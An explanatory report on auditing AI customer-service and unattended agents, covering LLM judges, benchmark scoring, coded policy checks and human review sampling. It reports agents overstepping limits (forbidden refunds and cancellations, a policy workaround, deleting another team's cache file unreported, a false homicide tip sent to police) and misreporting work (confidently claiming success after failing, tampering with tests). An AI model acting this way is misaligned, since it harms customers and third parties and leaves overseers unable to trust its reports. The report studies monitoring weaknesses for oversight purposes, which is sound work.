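Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks with two AI agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each did every task three times without safeguards, and three times under each of three safeguards that reviewed changes before the AI agent made them. That produced 2,160 conversations, which Im scored in four ways:

- the benchmark's own scoring, based on the answer key;
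- an LLM judge that received the conversation and the tool calls;
- the same judge with the policy document added;
- a rule-based check of whether the AI agent changed data when the task called for a change, and left it alone when the task did not.

The judge repeated its own verdict in 98.2% of conversations but matched the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. Its consistency is less impressive than it looks, because it passed about 96% of all conversations, and two sets of random verdicts at that rate would match 92% of the time.

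To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the AI agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed policy, and whether it had been right to change data or leave it alone.

The two people found policy compliance the hardest to agree on. At first they agreed on 65% of conversations, then they met to align their standards and scored compliance again. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, stayed at about 0.31. They settled the remaining differences by discussion. Against the final labels, none of the four evaluators did better on compliance than a rule that calls every conversation compliant.

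### The 11 forbidden actions

The two people confirmed a forbidden action in 11 of the 120 conversations. The main judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. Im had shortened the judge's input by cutting long tool results and the middle of long conversations, which could have removed the evidence. But when Im repeated the test with nothing cut, the judge still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

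The table shows the results with the full input, including results for two stronger judges. A wrong decision means the AI agent changed data when it shouldn't have, didn't make a change it should have, or made the wrong change.

| Evaluator | Forbidden actions caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
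| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 forbidden actions. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations. A company that used it this way would have to recheck most of its good conversations.

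Some of those 40 may have contained real faults. The two people had agreed to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an AI agent could skip a required check and still count as compliant if the result was right. A judge given the policy might reasonably fail such a conversation, though skipped checks are probably too rare to explain most of the 40.

Eleven cases are too few to estimate detection rates precisely. If the cases were independent, a judge that missed all 11 could still have a true detection rate as high as 24%. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught five of the 11, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 77%. The uncertainty is larger if several of the 11 came from the same task, which is possible because Im ran each task 24 times.

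The main judge was also a small model from April 2025, and all three judges came from OpenAI. Newer models may do much better. The finding that this judge was too lenient in general has stronger support, because it rests on all 2,160 conversations.

### Why the rule-based check caught all 11

The rule-based check uses no language model. It checks the answer key for whether the task called for any change to data, and the system record for whether the AI agent made one. It fails the conversation if the two don't match.

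The check caught all 11 conversations that Im counted as containing a forbidden action, but this is little evidence of its quality. Im counted a conversation if people judged the decision wrong and the AI agent had made a change when the answer key expected none. The check fails every conversation that meets the second condition, so it was bound to catch all 11.

The check caught 24 of the 53 wrong decisions. These were the 11 forbidden actions and 13 cases in which the AI agent failed to make a required change. In 25 of the 29 cases it missed, the task required a change and the AI agent made one, but the content or timing was wrong. For example, an AI agent that moves a passenger to the wrong flight passes this check. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught more of the wrong decisions (34), but also marked more of the correct conversations as failures.

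Im suggests that companies could specify for each type of request whether a change should happen. That would work for a question about opening hours, which should never change anything. But whether to cancel a booking or refund a fee depends on the customer's records, so for those requests a company has to write the policy's conditions into the check.

### Right results after skipped checks

Comparing the final database with an answer key can also miss failures. Suppose a customer says they booked a flight this morning, and the AI agent cancels it under a 24-hour rule without looking up the booking date. If the customer is right, the database ends up correct, even though the agent would have made a forbidden cancellation if the customer was wrong.

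Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, searched for such lucky results in tau2-bench's airline tasks. Their software turned the written policy into code that looked up the facts needed for each decision. For every change an AI agent made, they checked whether the agent had already obtained those facts from one of its tools, not just from the customer.

Six models were each tested in 200 conversations. In 8–17% of the conversations where the AI agent changed data, it skipped a required check but still left the database in the correct state. The check it skipped most often was confirming that a new flight was available before moving a passenger to it.

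*PolicyGuide* (2026) later counted individual changes instead of conversations. In runs that passed the benchmark's scoring, an ordinary AI agent made 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes without a required lookup.

These customers got the right result, so an auditor counting the people the AI agent harmed should not include them. But the skipped checks show how the AI agent would treat a dishonest customer. In Im's example, the AI agent cancelled a booking for a customer who falsely claimed to have approval.

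This kind of test depends on the quality of its code. Rabinovich and colleagues tried two versions of the part of the code that searches the tool calls, each written by a different language model. They ran both on about 400 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled. Both versions found every skipped check. One raised no false alarms, but more than half of the other's alarms were false.

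### Judges that trust a confident ending

AI agents often end failed conversations by confidently claiming success, so judges may miss the failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani, tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench conversations. One test was whether they could tell real successes from failures that ended with words such as "successfully" or "all set".

Advani measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, scored 0.58 with the whole conversation and 0.64 when Advani removed the AI agent's last message. Giving it the task's expected actions along with the whole conversation raised its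 score only to 0.63.

Advani identified failures in this test by a failed benchmark score and the wording of the last message, so not all of them were false claims. An AI agent that issued a forbidden refund and truthfully reported it would also count. The result therefore shows that judges are weak at detecting failed conversations in general. This test also used older models as judges.

A simple program that learned which words tend to appear in failed conversations scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It scored no more than 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A company would probably have to train it on its own labelled conversations.

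Advani also reports that when each flagged a tenth of conversations for review, the program found 72% of these failures and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that such failures made up about 7% of the program's test conversations and 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find no more than 22% of the failures by flagging a tenth of the conversations.

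There is also evidence that judges can use tool records well. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in the work of an AI agent on a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not detect them. When the same small model was told to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 faultless runs.

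The support desk followed a script and each run had a single fault, which probably made the faults easy to find. Advani also told judges to go through the conversation turn by turn, and the best score was 0.59. Finding these failures requires access to the tool records, but that may not be enough on harder conversations.

### Writing checks against company records

A company can check some decisions without a judge by turning its policy into code. The most useful rules to code first are those for tool calls that change data or move money. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *SABER* (2025) found that each additional deviation from the expected number of such changes cut the odds of success by 55–92% in airline tasks and 87–96% in retail tasks.

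For example, the broadband company refunds its $80 exit fee only if it failed to fix a reported fault within 30 days. One rule checks the fault log to establish whether policy allowed the refund. A second checks the tool calls to establish whether the AI agent opened the log before issuing the refund. The table applies both rules to four invented refunds.

| Fault log when the AI agent issued the refund | Did it open the log first? | Did policy allow the refund? | Result |
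|---|---|---|---|
| No fault reported | No | No | Forbidden action |
| Fault fixed after 12 days | Yes | No | Forbidden action |
| Fault unfixed after 32 days | No | Yes | Right result, skipped check |
| Fault unfixed after 40 days | Yes | Yes | Correct |

The two forbidden refunds need different fixes. In the first case, the AI agent never looked at the log. In the second, it had the facts but either misread the rule or gave in to the customer.

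The rules have to use the log as it stood at the time of the refund. If an engineer adds a missing fault report the next day, a check that reads the current log will wrongly pass the refund. The company therefore has to keep dated versions of its records, or store the relevant entries with each refund.

Language models can help write the rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes a Microsoft tool that extracts rules from an AI agent's instructions and checks the agent's logs against them. Someone who knows the policy should review the extracted rules, because a misread rule will give the same wrong verdict every time.

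The same code can also run before a change and block it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such rules on tau2-bench's airline tasks, and GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The AI agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the rules, and in at most one of 16 without them.

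Rules can also be badly wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the changes their rules blocked with the answer key. All 161 cancellations blocked by the cancellation rule should have been blocked, but only two of the 42 changes blocked by the baggage rule were actual errors. A company that used the baggage rule in an audit would get 20 false alarms for every real error.

Another set of rules was more accurate. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), rules for the same airline tasks blocked 33 attempted changes across 100 conversations, including 14 forbidden cancellations. The rules blocked none of the 49 changes in the answer key when the researchers ran those changes through them in order.

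Im's safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden actions. They used a language model to review each change, and the model received a shortened version of the conversation instead of the database. In one retail case, the shortened version left out the line showing that an order was still pending. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, and the system ended the conversation without making the change.

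Some tools enforce policy themselves. Reddy and colleagues note that tau2-bench's retail tools reject many forbidden changes, while its airline tools carry out any correctly formatted request. That may be one reason Im found forbidden actions in 19.3% of airline conversations without safeguards and only 0.8% of retail ones. Another possible reason, according to Im, is that fewer of the retail tasks require a refusal.

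Simpler checks, such as looking for error messages, catch much less. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026), rules that checked only the status of each step detected 31.0% of 29 failed retail runs, fewer than any language model tested. A forbidden refund usually produces no error message, because the payment system does what the AI agent requests.

Checking that the AI agent called the required tools is also a weak test. In the October study of support tasks by Laskar and colleagues, Ministral-8B passed a rule-based check of tool use and completion in 86.8% of conversations, but five LLM judges gave it a pass in an average of 10.8%.

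### When the policy does not give a clear answer

Code can apply a 30-day limit but can't determine what counts as "exceptional circumstances". Even rules that look precise can leave gaps. *Soteria* (2026) describes an AI agent that upgraded a booking to business class to make the booking eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. *Soteria* calls this a workaround that policy does not permit, but tau2-bench gave the run full marks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined a run involving the same bookings and treated the upgrade as a legitimate customer request.

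The benchmark's maintainers have not settled these questions either. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but not the policy. The τ³-bench answer key allows a workaround in one task and forbids it in another, although the same policy clause applies to both.

Some older answer keys were wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The faults in the others included answer keys with flight cancellations that policy forbade. Such errors affect any score based on an answer key, including the benchmark scores in Im's study. This is less of a concern for the 11 forbidden actions, because two people who had not seen the key also judged those decisions wrong.

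*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) examines how a series of changes can break policy even if each one passes its own check. Suppose an AI agent may refund up to $100 without approval. Two $80 refunds for the same complaint would each pass a rule that checks payments separately, even though they total $160. The company needs another rule that adds up refunds by customer and complaint.

Other decisions depend on facts the AI agent can't see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent sending a document without knowing who the recipient is or what the document is for. A company can check such decisions against records the agent had no access to, such as a staff directory or a list of confidential files. If no system holds the missing fact, a person has to find it.

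### Failures that leave no trace in the records

Many of the failures that harm customers involve no change to data. The table compares what an auditor could find in each source.

| Failure | Transcript | System record |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refund | A friendly conversation about a refund | A refund with no qualifying fault |
| Refund promised but never issued | A promise | No refund |
| Refund wrongly refused | A refusal | No refund, although the fault log supports one |
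| Invented policy or wrong fee | The false statement | Usually nothing |
| Required disclosure left out | The missing words | Usually nothing |
| Private data revealed | The data | A lookup that may have been legitimate |
| Misheard amount | The wrong amount | The same wrong amount |

Checking Air Canada's database would not have shown that its chatbot had misinformed Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, because the booking would have looked normal.

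Software can check some of an AI agent's statements. For example, if the agent says the exit fee is $40, a program can extract the amount and compare it with the price list. Searching the conversation for one exact phrase is less reliable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a customer who asked what their remaining flights cost. The AI agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but tau2-bench marked the conversation as failed because its answer key required the text "1628".

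To find broken promises, a company has to compare transcripts with system records. It can search the transcripts for statements such as "I have refunded your fee" and look for a matching payment in the records. A successful tool call may show only that the payment system accepted the request, so the check should also confirm that the money reached the customer.

Wrong refusals are easy to miss because they don't appear in a list of changes. To find them, the company has to check requests that ended without a change against the same policy rules. In Im's sample, the AI agent had failed to make a required change in 13 of the 53 wrong decisions.

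A misheard amount is the same in both sources, so only the recording, or a complaint from the customer, will reveal the mistake.

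## Combining machine judges with human reviewers

System records, LLM judges and human reviewers each catch failures that the others miss. A company can combine all three and reserve human review for the conversations where software is least reliable.

### Four layers of checks

Suppose the broadband company with the $80 exit fee wants to audit its AI agent. It could use four layers:

1. Software compares every system record with coded rules, such as the 30-day rule for refunding the fee. This catches forbidden actions that look harmless in the transcript.
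2. An LLM judge reads every conversation, along with the tool calls, the policy and the results of the record checks. It looks for failures that leave no trace in the records, such as a wrong fee.
3. People review conversations that the software or the judge flagged. They confirm or reject each failure, look for its cause and have the customer's case corrected.
4. People review a random sample of the conversations that nothing flagged. This shows how many failures the first two layers miss.

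The company needs the fourth layer even though reviewers will find almost nothing wrong. Without it, the company can't tell whether the AI agent never fails or the judge misses every failure.

Simple software can sometimes catch problems that a machine judge misses. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini models with three human raters on recordings of a Salesforce voice agent. When the researchers added a distortion called clipping to eight recordings, people gave all eight lower scores for audio clarity, but the main judge didn't lower its score for any of them. The researchers suggest detecting clipping with ordinary audio software and sending those calls to human reviewers.

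Human reviewers should also judge more of the subjective questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), a study of an AI agent that directs customers to the right help, found that automated ratings matched human ones 76–92% of the time on objective criteria and about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy.

### A million conversations

Suppose the AI agent has 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 0.5% of them are bad. The judge flags 80% of the bad conversations and clears 95% of the good ones.

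| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Good | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| Total | 53,750 | 946,250 | 1,000,000 |

The judge wrongly flags only one good conversation in 20, but good conversations outnumber bad ones by 199 to one, so only 7.4% of its flags are correct.

The flags are still useful, because reviewers would read about 13 flagged conversations for each failure they found, compared with 200 chosen at random. But there are far too many flags for most companies to check. The table shows how many six-hour days it would take to check them all at three published review speeds.

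| Where people reviewed | Minutes per conversation | Reviewer days for 53,750 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce voice agent | 6–8 | 900–1,200 |
| Nashville emergency calls | 11.5 | 1,700 |
| Retail and telecoms voice agents | 24–36 | 3,600–5,400 |

The slowest speed comes from Singh and colleagues, whose annotators also traced speech recognition errors. The Nashville figure comes from *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025), a study of human call-takers at the city's emergency centre, which reviewed 3.32% of its calls. At that speed, the broadband company would need about 82 full-time reviewers just to check the flags.

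Chen and colleagues built software to shorten these reviews. With the centre's staff, they turned its manuals into 2,215 requirements, each with conditions for when it applies. A language model answers narrow questions about a call, such as whether the patient is breathing, and logical rules use the answers to fill in the scorecard. The centre has used the software on 1,701 calls and saved an estimated 312 hours. That is 11 minutes per call, nearly as long as a normal review, so the estimate seems to allow very little time for people to check the software's work.

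### Reducing the number of flags

The quickest way to reduce the workload is to make the judge better at clearing good conversations. If it cleared 99% of them instead of 95%, it would raise 13,950 flags, of which 29% would be correct.

The company could also send the flagged conversations to a second, stronger judge. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), a study of judges that check database queries, reports that judging 1,000 questions costs $0.10 with a small self-hosted model and $30 with Claude Opus. At those rates, the small model could judge all million conversations for $100, and Opus could recheck the flagged ones for about $1,600, though long conversations would cost more.

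If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 5,700 flags would remain and 56% would be correct. Checking them at the Nashville speed would take about 180 reviewer days. The second judge would also wrongly clear 800 of the 4,000 real failures. In practice, it would probably remove fewer false alarms, because language models tend to make errors on the same conversations.

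Another way to save reviewers' time is confidence routing, which sends only the judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge or a person. But confident answers to hard questions can often be wrong. In the November study by Laskar and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions chose a call's outcome from 30 labels. It was at least 90% confident in 44% of its answers, but only 75% of those were right.

A model's confident mistakes can also have a common cause. When the decision model JEV identified what customers wanted, it made 14 confident errors, and in 12 of them it assigned a purpose to a request that matched none of the options. A company that reviewed only uncertain verdicts would miss these mistakes, so its random sample has to include conversations that the judge cleared with high confidence.

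Many flags may have the same cause. If the AI agent wrongly quotes a $40 exit fee in 600 conversations, a reviewer can confirm the mistake in one of them and software can find the other 599.

### Correcting the failure rate for the judge's mistakes

The judge in the example flags 5.375% of conversations, more than ten times the true failure rate. A company that knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for this. It needs two figures:

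- sensitivity: the share of bad conversations that the judge flags, here 80%;
- specificity: the share of good conversations that it clears, here 95%.

Rearranging the formula given earlier for the failure rate that software reports gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.05375 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00375 / 0.75, or 0.5%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three inputs.

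Small errors in the specificity change the result a lot. If the company assumes 95% but the judge actually clears 95.5% of good conversations, the judge raises 48,775 flags and the formula gives (0.048775 − 0.05) / 0.75, or −0.16%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the company would at least know something was wrong. If the judge instead clears slightly less than 95%, the estimate is too high but still believable, so the company could miss the error.

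| Actual specificity | Flags | Estimated failure rate, assuming 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | 58,725 | 1.16% |
| 95.0% | 53,750 | 0.50% |
| 95.5% | 48,775 | −0.16% |

The formula also can't help if the judge never flags anything, because it can then return only zero or a negative number. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, but a human review confirmed 23 defects.

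The judge had detected many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of a later set of 220 conversations. Most notes described faults in how the agent handled the shopping cart or the customer's confirmation of an order. The scorecard had no category for these faults, so the judge almost always filed them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. A company should therefore check that a serious failure on the scorecard sends the conversation to a person.

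### Why rare failures need many labels

To estimate the judge's sensitivity to within ten percentage points, the company needs about 61 bad conversations. At a failure rate of 0.5%, reviewers would have to read about 12,300 random conversations to find that many. They can't use only bad conversations that the judge flagged, because the judge would appear to have caught every one. They could plant known failures instead, but invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

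Good conversations are easy to find, but the company needs many of them because its figure for specificity must be very precise. A sample of about 7,300 would give a margin of error of half a percentage point either way, and the table above shows how much difference half a point makes.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same human labels alone, treated as a random sample. If a judge is 90% accurate on both good and bad conversations, the correction helps only when the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. For a failure rate of 0.5%, the judge would have to be about 99.5% accurate on both.

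Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids this problem. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's flag rate across all conversations and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in a labelled random sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on the judge:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + weight × (judge's flag rate on the other conversations − judge's flag rate in the sample).

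If the machine judge's scores are given a weight of zero, the combined estimate is just the human estimate. A well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone, even if the judge is biased.

The savings can be small when bad conversations are rare, though. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by roughly *R*², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's verdicts explain. For the judge in the example, *R*² is about 58% when half of all conversations are bad, but only 5.5% when 0.5% are bad.

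The four-layer design can save far more reviews because it lets the company choose which conversations people read. The table shows roughly how many reviews the company would need to estimate the 0.5% failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

| Method | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|
| Random sample, without the judge | 19,000 |
| Judge's flag rate, corrected with the formula | Hundreds of thousands |
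| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 18,000 |
| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | 7,700 |

The best split for the last method is about 2,400 flagged conversations and 5,300 unflagged ones. Reviewers would typically find about 180 failures in the flagged sample and six in the unflagged one. Scaled up to all conversations, that is about 4,000 failures that the judge flagged and 1,100 that it missed, which together make up 0.51% of conversations. At the Nashville speed, the review would take about 250 reviewer days, compared with 1,700 to check every flagged conversation.

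Based on the same reviews, the judge appears to have caught 79% of failures. But this estimate rests on a count of only six, which is compatible with anything from about 400 to 2,300 missed failures, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 91%.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample. If they wrongly failed one good conversation in 1,000, they would add about five false failures to the six real ones. A second person should confirm every failure found there, which takes little time. Overlooked failures are harder to correct. Two annotators independently checked 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, and one missed at least six of the 15 genuine defects the pair found.

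### Newer ways to use fewer labels

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate and rejects solutions outside that range. This can introduce a small bias, but it makes the estimate less erratic when labels are scarce. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Dividing the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

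Other researchers choose cases for review as they go. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) does this and uses a confidence interval that stays valid whenever reviewers stop. To estimate the share of news headlines that contained misinformation, its method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best rival method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and the interval was ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to measure a failure rate of 0.5%.

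*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) deals with much rarer failures, estimating rates as low as a few in 100,000 from a single batch of 1,024 labelled runs. Ordinary random sampling with the same number of labels would have found no failures at most of those rates. However, the tests covered short expressions and computer code, and some used earlier and later training versions of the same model. A company that rents its AI agent from a supplier is unlikely to have those versions.

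### Re-testing after a change

A new judge can rank conversations much as the old one did but give them very different scores. When Sayyad and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model matched people's rankings about as well as the old one, but its scores for audio clarity averaged 2.8 out of 5, while people's averaged 4.3. A company that sent every call with a score below 4 to a reviewer would have far more calls to check after such a switch.

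Before switching judges, a company can run the new one on conversations that people have already labelled. It also needs to know which judge produced each past verdict. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the retailer Lowe's. It judges about 50,000 chatbot records a day and stores the judge model, prompt version and settings with every result. People checked 12,980 of more than two million records and gave each one label. The main accuracy figures from this check are for sorting records by topic and judging translations, so they don't show how well the system detects false statements.

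The old labels are not enough when the AI agent changes, because the judge's error rates may change too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with exam questions whose answers were known. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. The correction formula divides by this number, so a low value greatly magnifies any error. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct both models' scores, in one comparison the worse model came out ahead with high confidence.

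A much smaller change could mislead the broadband company. Suppose an update to its AI agent raises the judge's specificity from 95% to 95.2% but leaves the true failure rate at 0.5%. With the old figures, the formula would give 0.23%, and the company would think failures had halved. The formula still works if the AI agent fails more or less often, but not if its conversations become easier or harder to judge. People therefore need to label a fresh sample after each important update.

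### Turning failures into repeatable tests

When reviewers confirm a failure, the company can save it as a test, and should remove personal details before doing so. For a forbidden refund of the exit fee, the test would contain the customer's request, a copy of the account showing no reported fault, and the correct result, which is no refund. A simulated customer then asks for the refund in several ways, and software checks whether the AI agent issued it. The company should run the test many times, because an AI agent that fails one attempt in ten will usually pass a single run.

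These tests should run before every update, because old faults can return. Zhang and colleagues found 14 new failure patterns in a later batch of conversations, and several were faults that had come back after being fixed. They recommend using automatic judging as a minimum check for known problems and relying on people to find new ones.

Stoianov and colleagues also trained T-Tech's AI agent to avoid the ten recurring errors described earlier. They replaced a general penalty for breaking rules with penalties for these errors and for not addressing the customer's need. With the new penalties, the share of faulty written answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need rose by ten percentage points.

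For live use, T-Tech also required that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversations contain a critical error. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7%, with an upper confidence limit of 1.6%. The reviewers were separate from the judges and checks used in training, so their finding is stronger evidence than a high score on those checks would be.

An AI agent can learn to pass familiar tests without getting better at anything else. The company should keep some tests out of training and continue to sample live conversations.

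### Who should run the audit

If one supplier sells both the AI agent and the judge, it benefits commercially when the judge reports few failures. It may also choose the scorecard and decide which scores trigger a human review. Even an honest supplier could tune both products on the same examples, so that they share blind spots.

A judge from another model family reduces one source of bias, but it doesn't remove the supplier's commercial interest. The reduction in bias may not always matter much either. In their November study, Laskar and colleagues ranked 22 judges by how closely each agreed with a GPT model, then with a Claude model, and the two rankings were almost identical.

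The supplier can still run the first two layers, since it has the tool records and software can check every conversation cheaply. The buyer should control the evidence used to test them. It can draw the random samples itself from a complete list of conversations, after checking that list against its telephone and chat logs for missing entries. Its own reviewers or an outside firm should label the samples, and the supplier should not see the samples in advance. The buyer can also mix in conversations with known failures to see whether the judge flags them. Its contract needs to give it the recordings, the system records and the version of the AI agent used in each conversation.

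A buyer may also want good results, for example to satisfy a regulator. In that case, someone outside both companies should choose the sample and review it, as TIGTA did when its staff listened to IRS calls themselves.

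## Agents that work without a customer on the line

Companies also use AI agents to write code, browse websites and do office tasks, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check of the result alone would probably have passed the run, because the agent had freed the space.

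### What a contact centre can rely on

Contact centre conversations are easier to review because they are short, a written procedure covers most of them, the customer may complain, and most requests belong to known types. Long unattended jobs often have none of these advantages.

Longer tasks are riskier because each tool call is another chance for the agent to do something wrong. If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a forbidden action, a conversation with five calls has a 0.5% chance of containing at least one forbidden action, while a programming job with 2,000 calls has an 86% chance. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each call in that job would need more than eight hours.

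A written procedure gives reviewers something to compare the work with. The broadband company has a 30-day rule for refunding its exit fee, but few companies have a rule for which files an AI agent may delete to save space. Without one, the reviewer of the build cache job would have to find out who was using the file.

The people harmed by an unattended job may not know that an AI agent was involved, and the person who ordered the work may see only a positive summary. Some users do complain in public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of this kind, which a language model sorted into categories. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of them and tampering with software tests in 1.2%. People notice a missing file more easily than a weakened test, so these shares may partly reflect what users can see. The reports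 also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many jobs went well.

The jobs AI agents do without a customer on the line vary too much for a company to sort them all by type of request, as it can with customer requests for refunds and address changes. It can still group them by what the agent did, such as deleting files, spending money or sending something to an outsider.

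### How well judges find faults in long runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the standard early test of LLM judges on this kind of work. It contains 1,302 runs in which AI agents used websites, for example to shop or update schedules in office software. Six experts labelled each run for success, needless actions that could cause side effects, and pointless repetition. The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges.

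No judge was right more than 70% of the time when it called a run successful. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were right 83.8% of the time when they did, but they identified only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the park's name.

Judges were much worse at spotting side effects, the closest thing in the study to a forbidden action. A judge based on GPT-4o mini found 70.8% of them when it could read the structure of the final web page, but it raised about 13 false alarms for every real one. When it also received a screenshot, it found only 31.9%, and the ratio of false alarms to real ones was no lower.

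Some judges believed what the AI agent wrote about its own work. In one run, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had made the purchase. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this claim.

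In customer service tests, judges that disagreed about pass rates still mostly agreed on which models were best, but that was less true here. On one set of web tasks, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-VL (42.3% to 33.3%). A GPT-4o judge put Qwen slightly ahead (52.6% to 50.0%), and so did the rules (29.5% to 25.6%). Each model did at most 100 of these tasks, so chance may explain part of the disagreement, and the judge's error rates may also have differed between the two models.

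Newer studies have tested whether judges notice a fault in a run that ends with the right answer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites work by Mohammadi in which judges found 45% of such faults. Mohammadi's results on a scripted support desk suggest that judges do better when told to check every step, though that costs more on a job with thousands of steps.

All these tasks are short compared with a day of programming. The judge models that Lù and colleagues tested are also old, and newer ones may read long runs much better.

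### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a police tip form, where the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site gave no description of the killer.

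Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit it from submitting forms.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so nobody complained. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of it from Anthropic. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates this to 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny gives the delay as two months.

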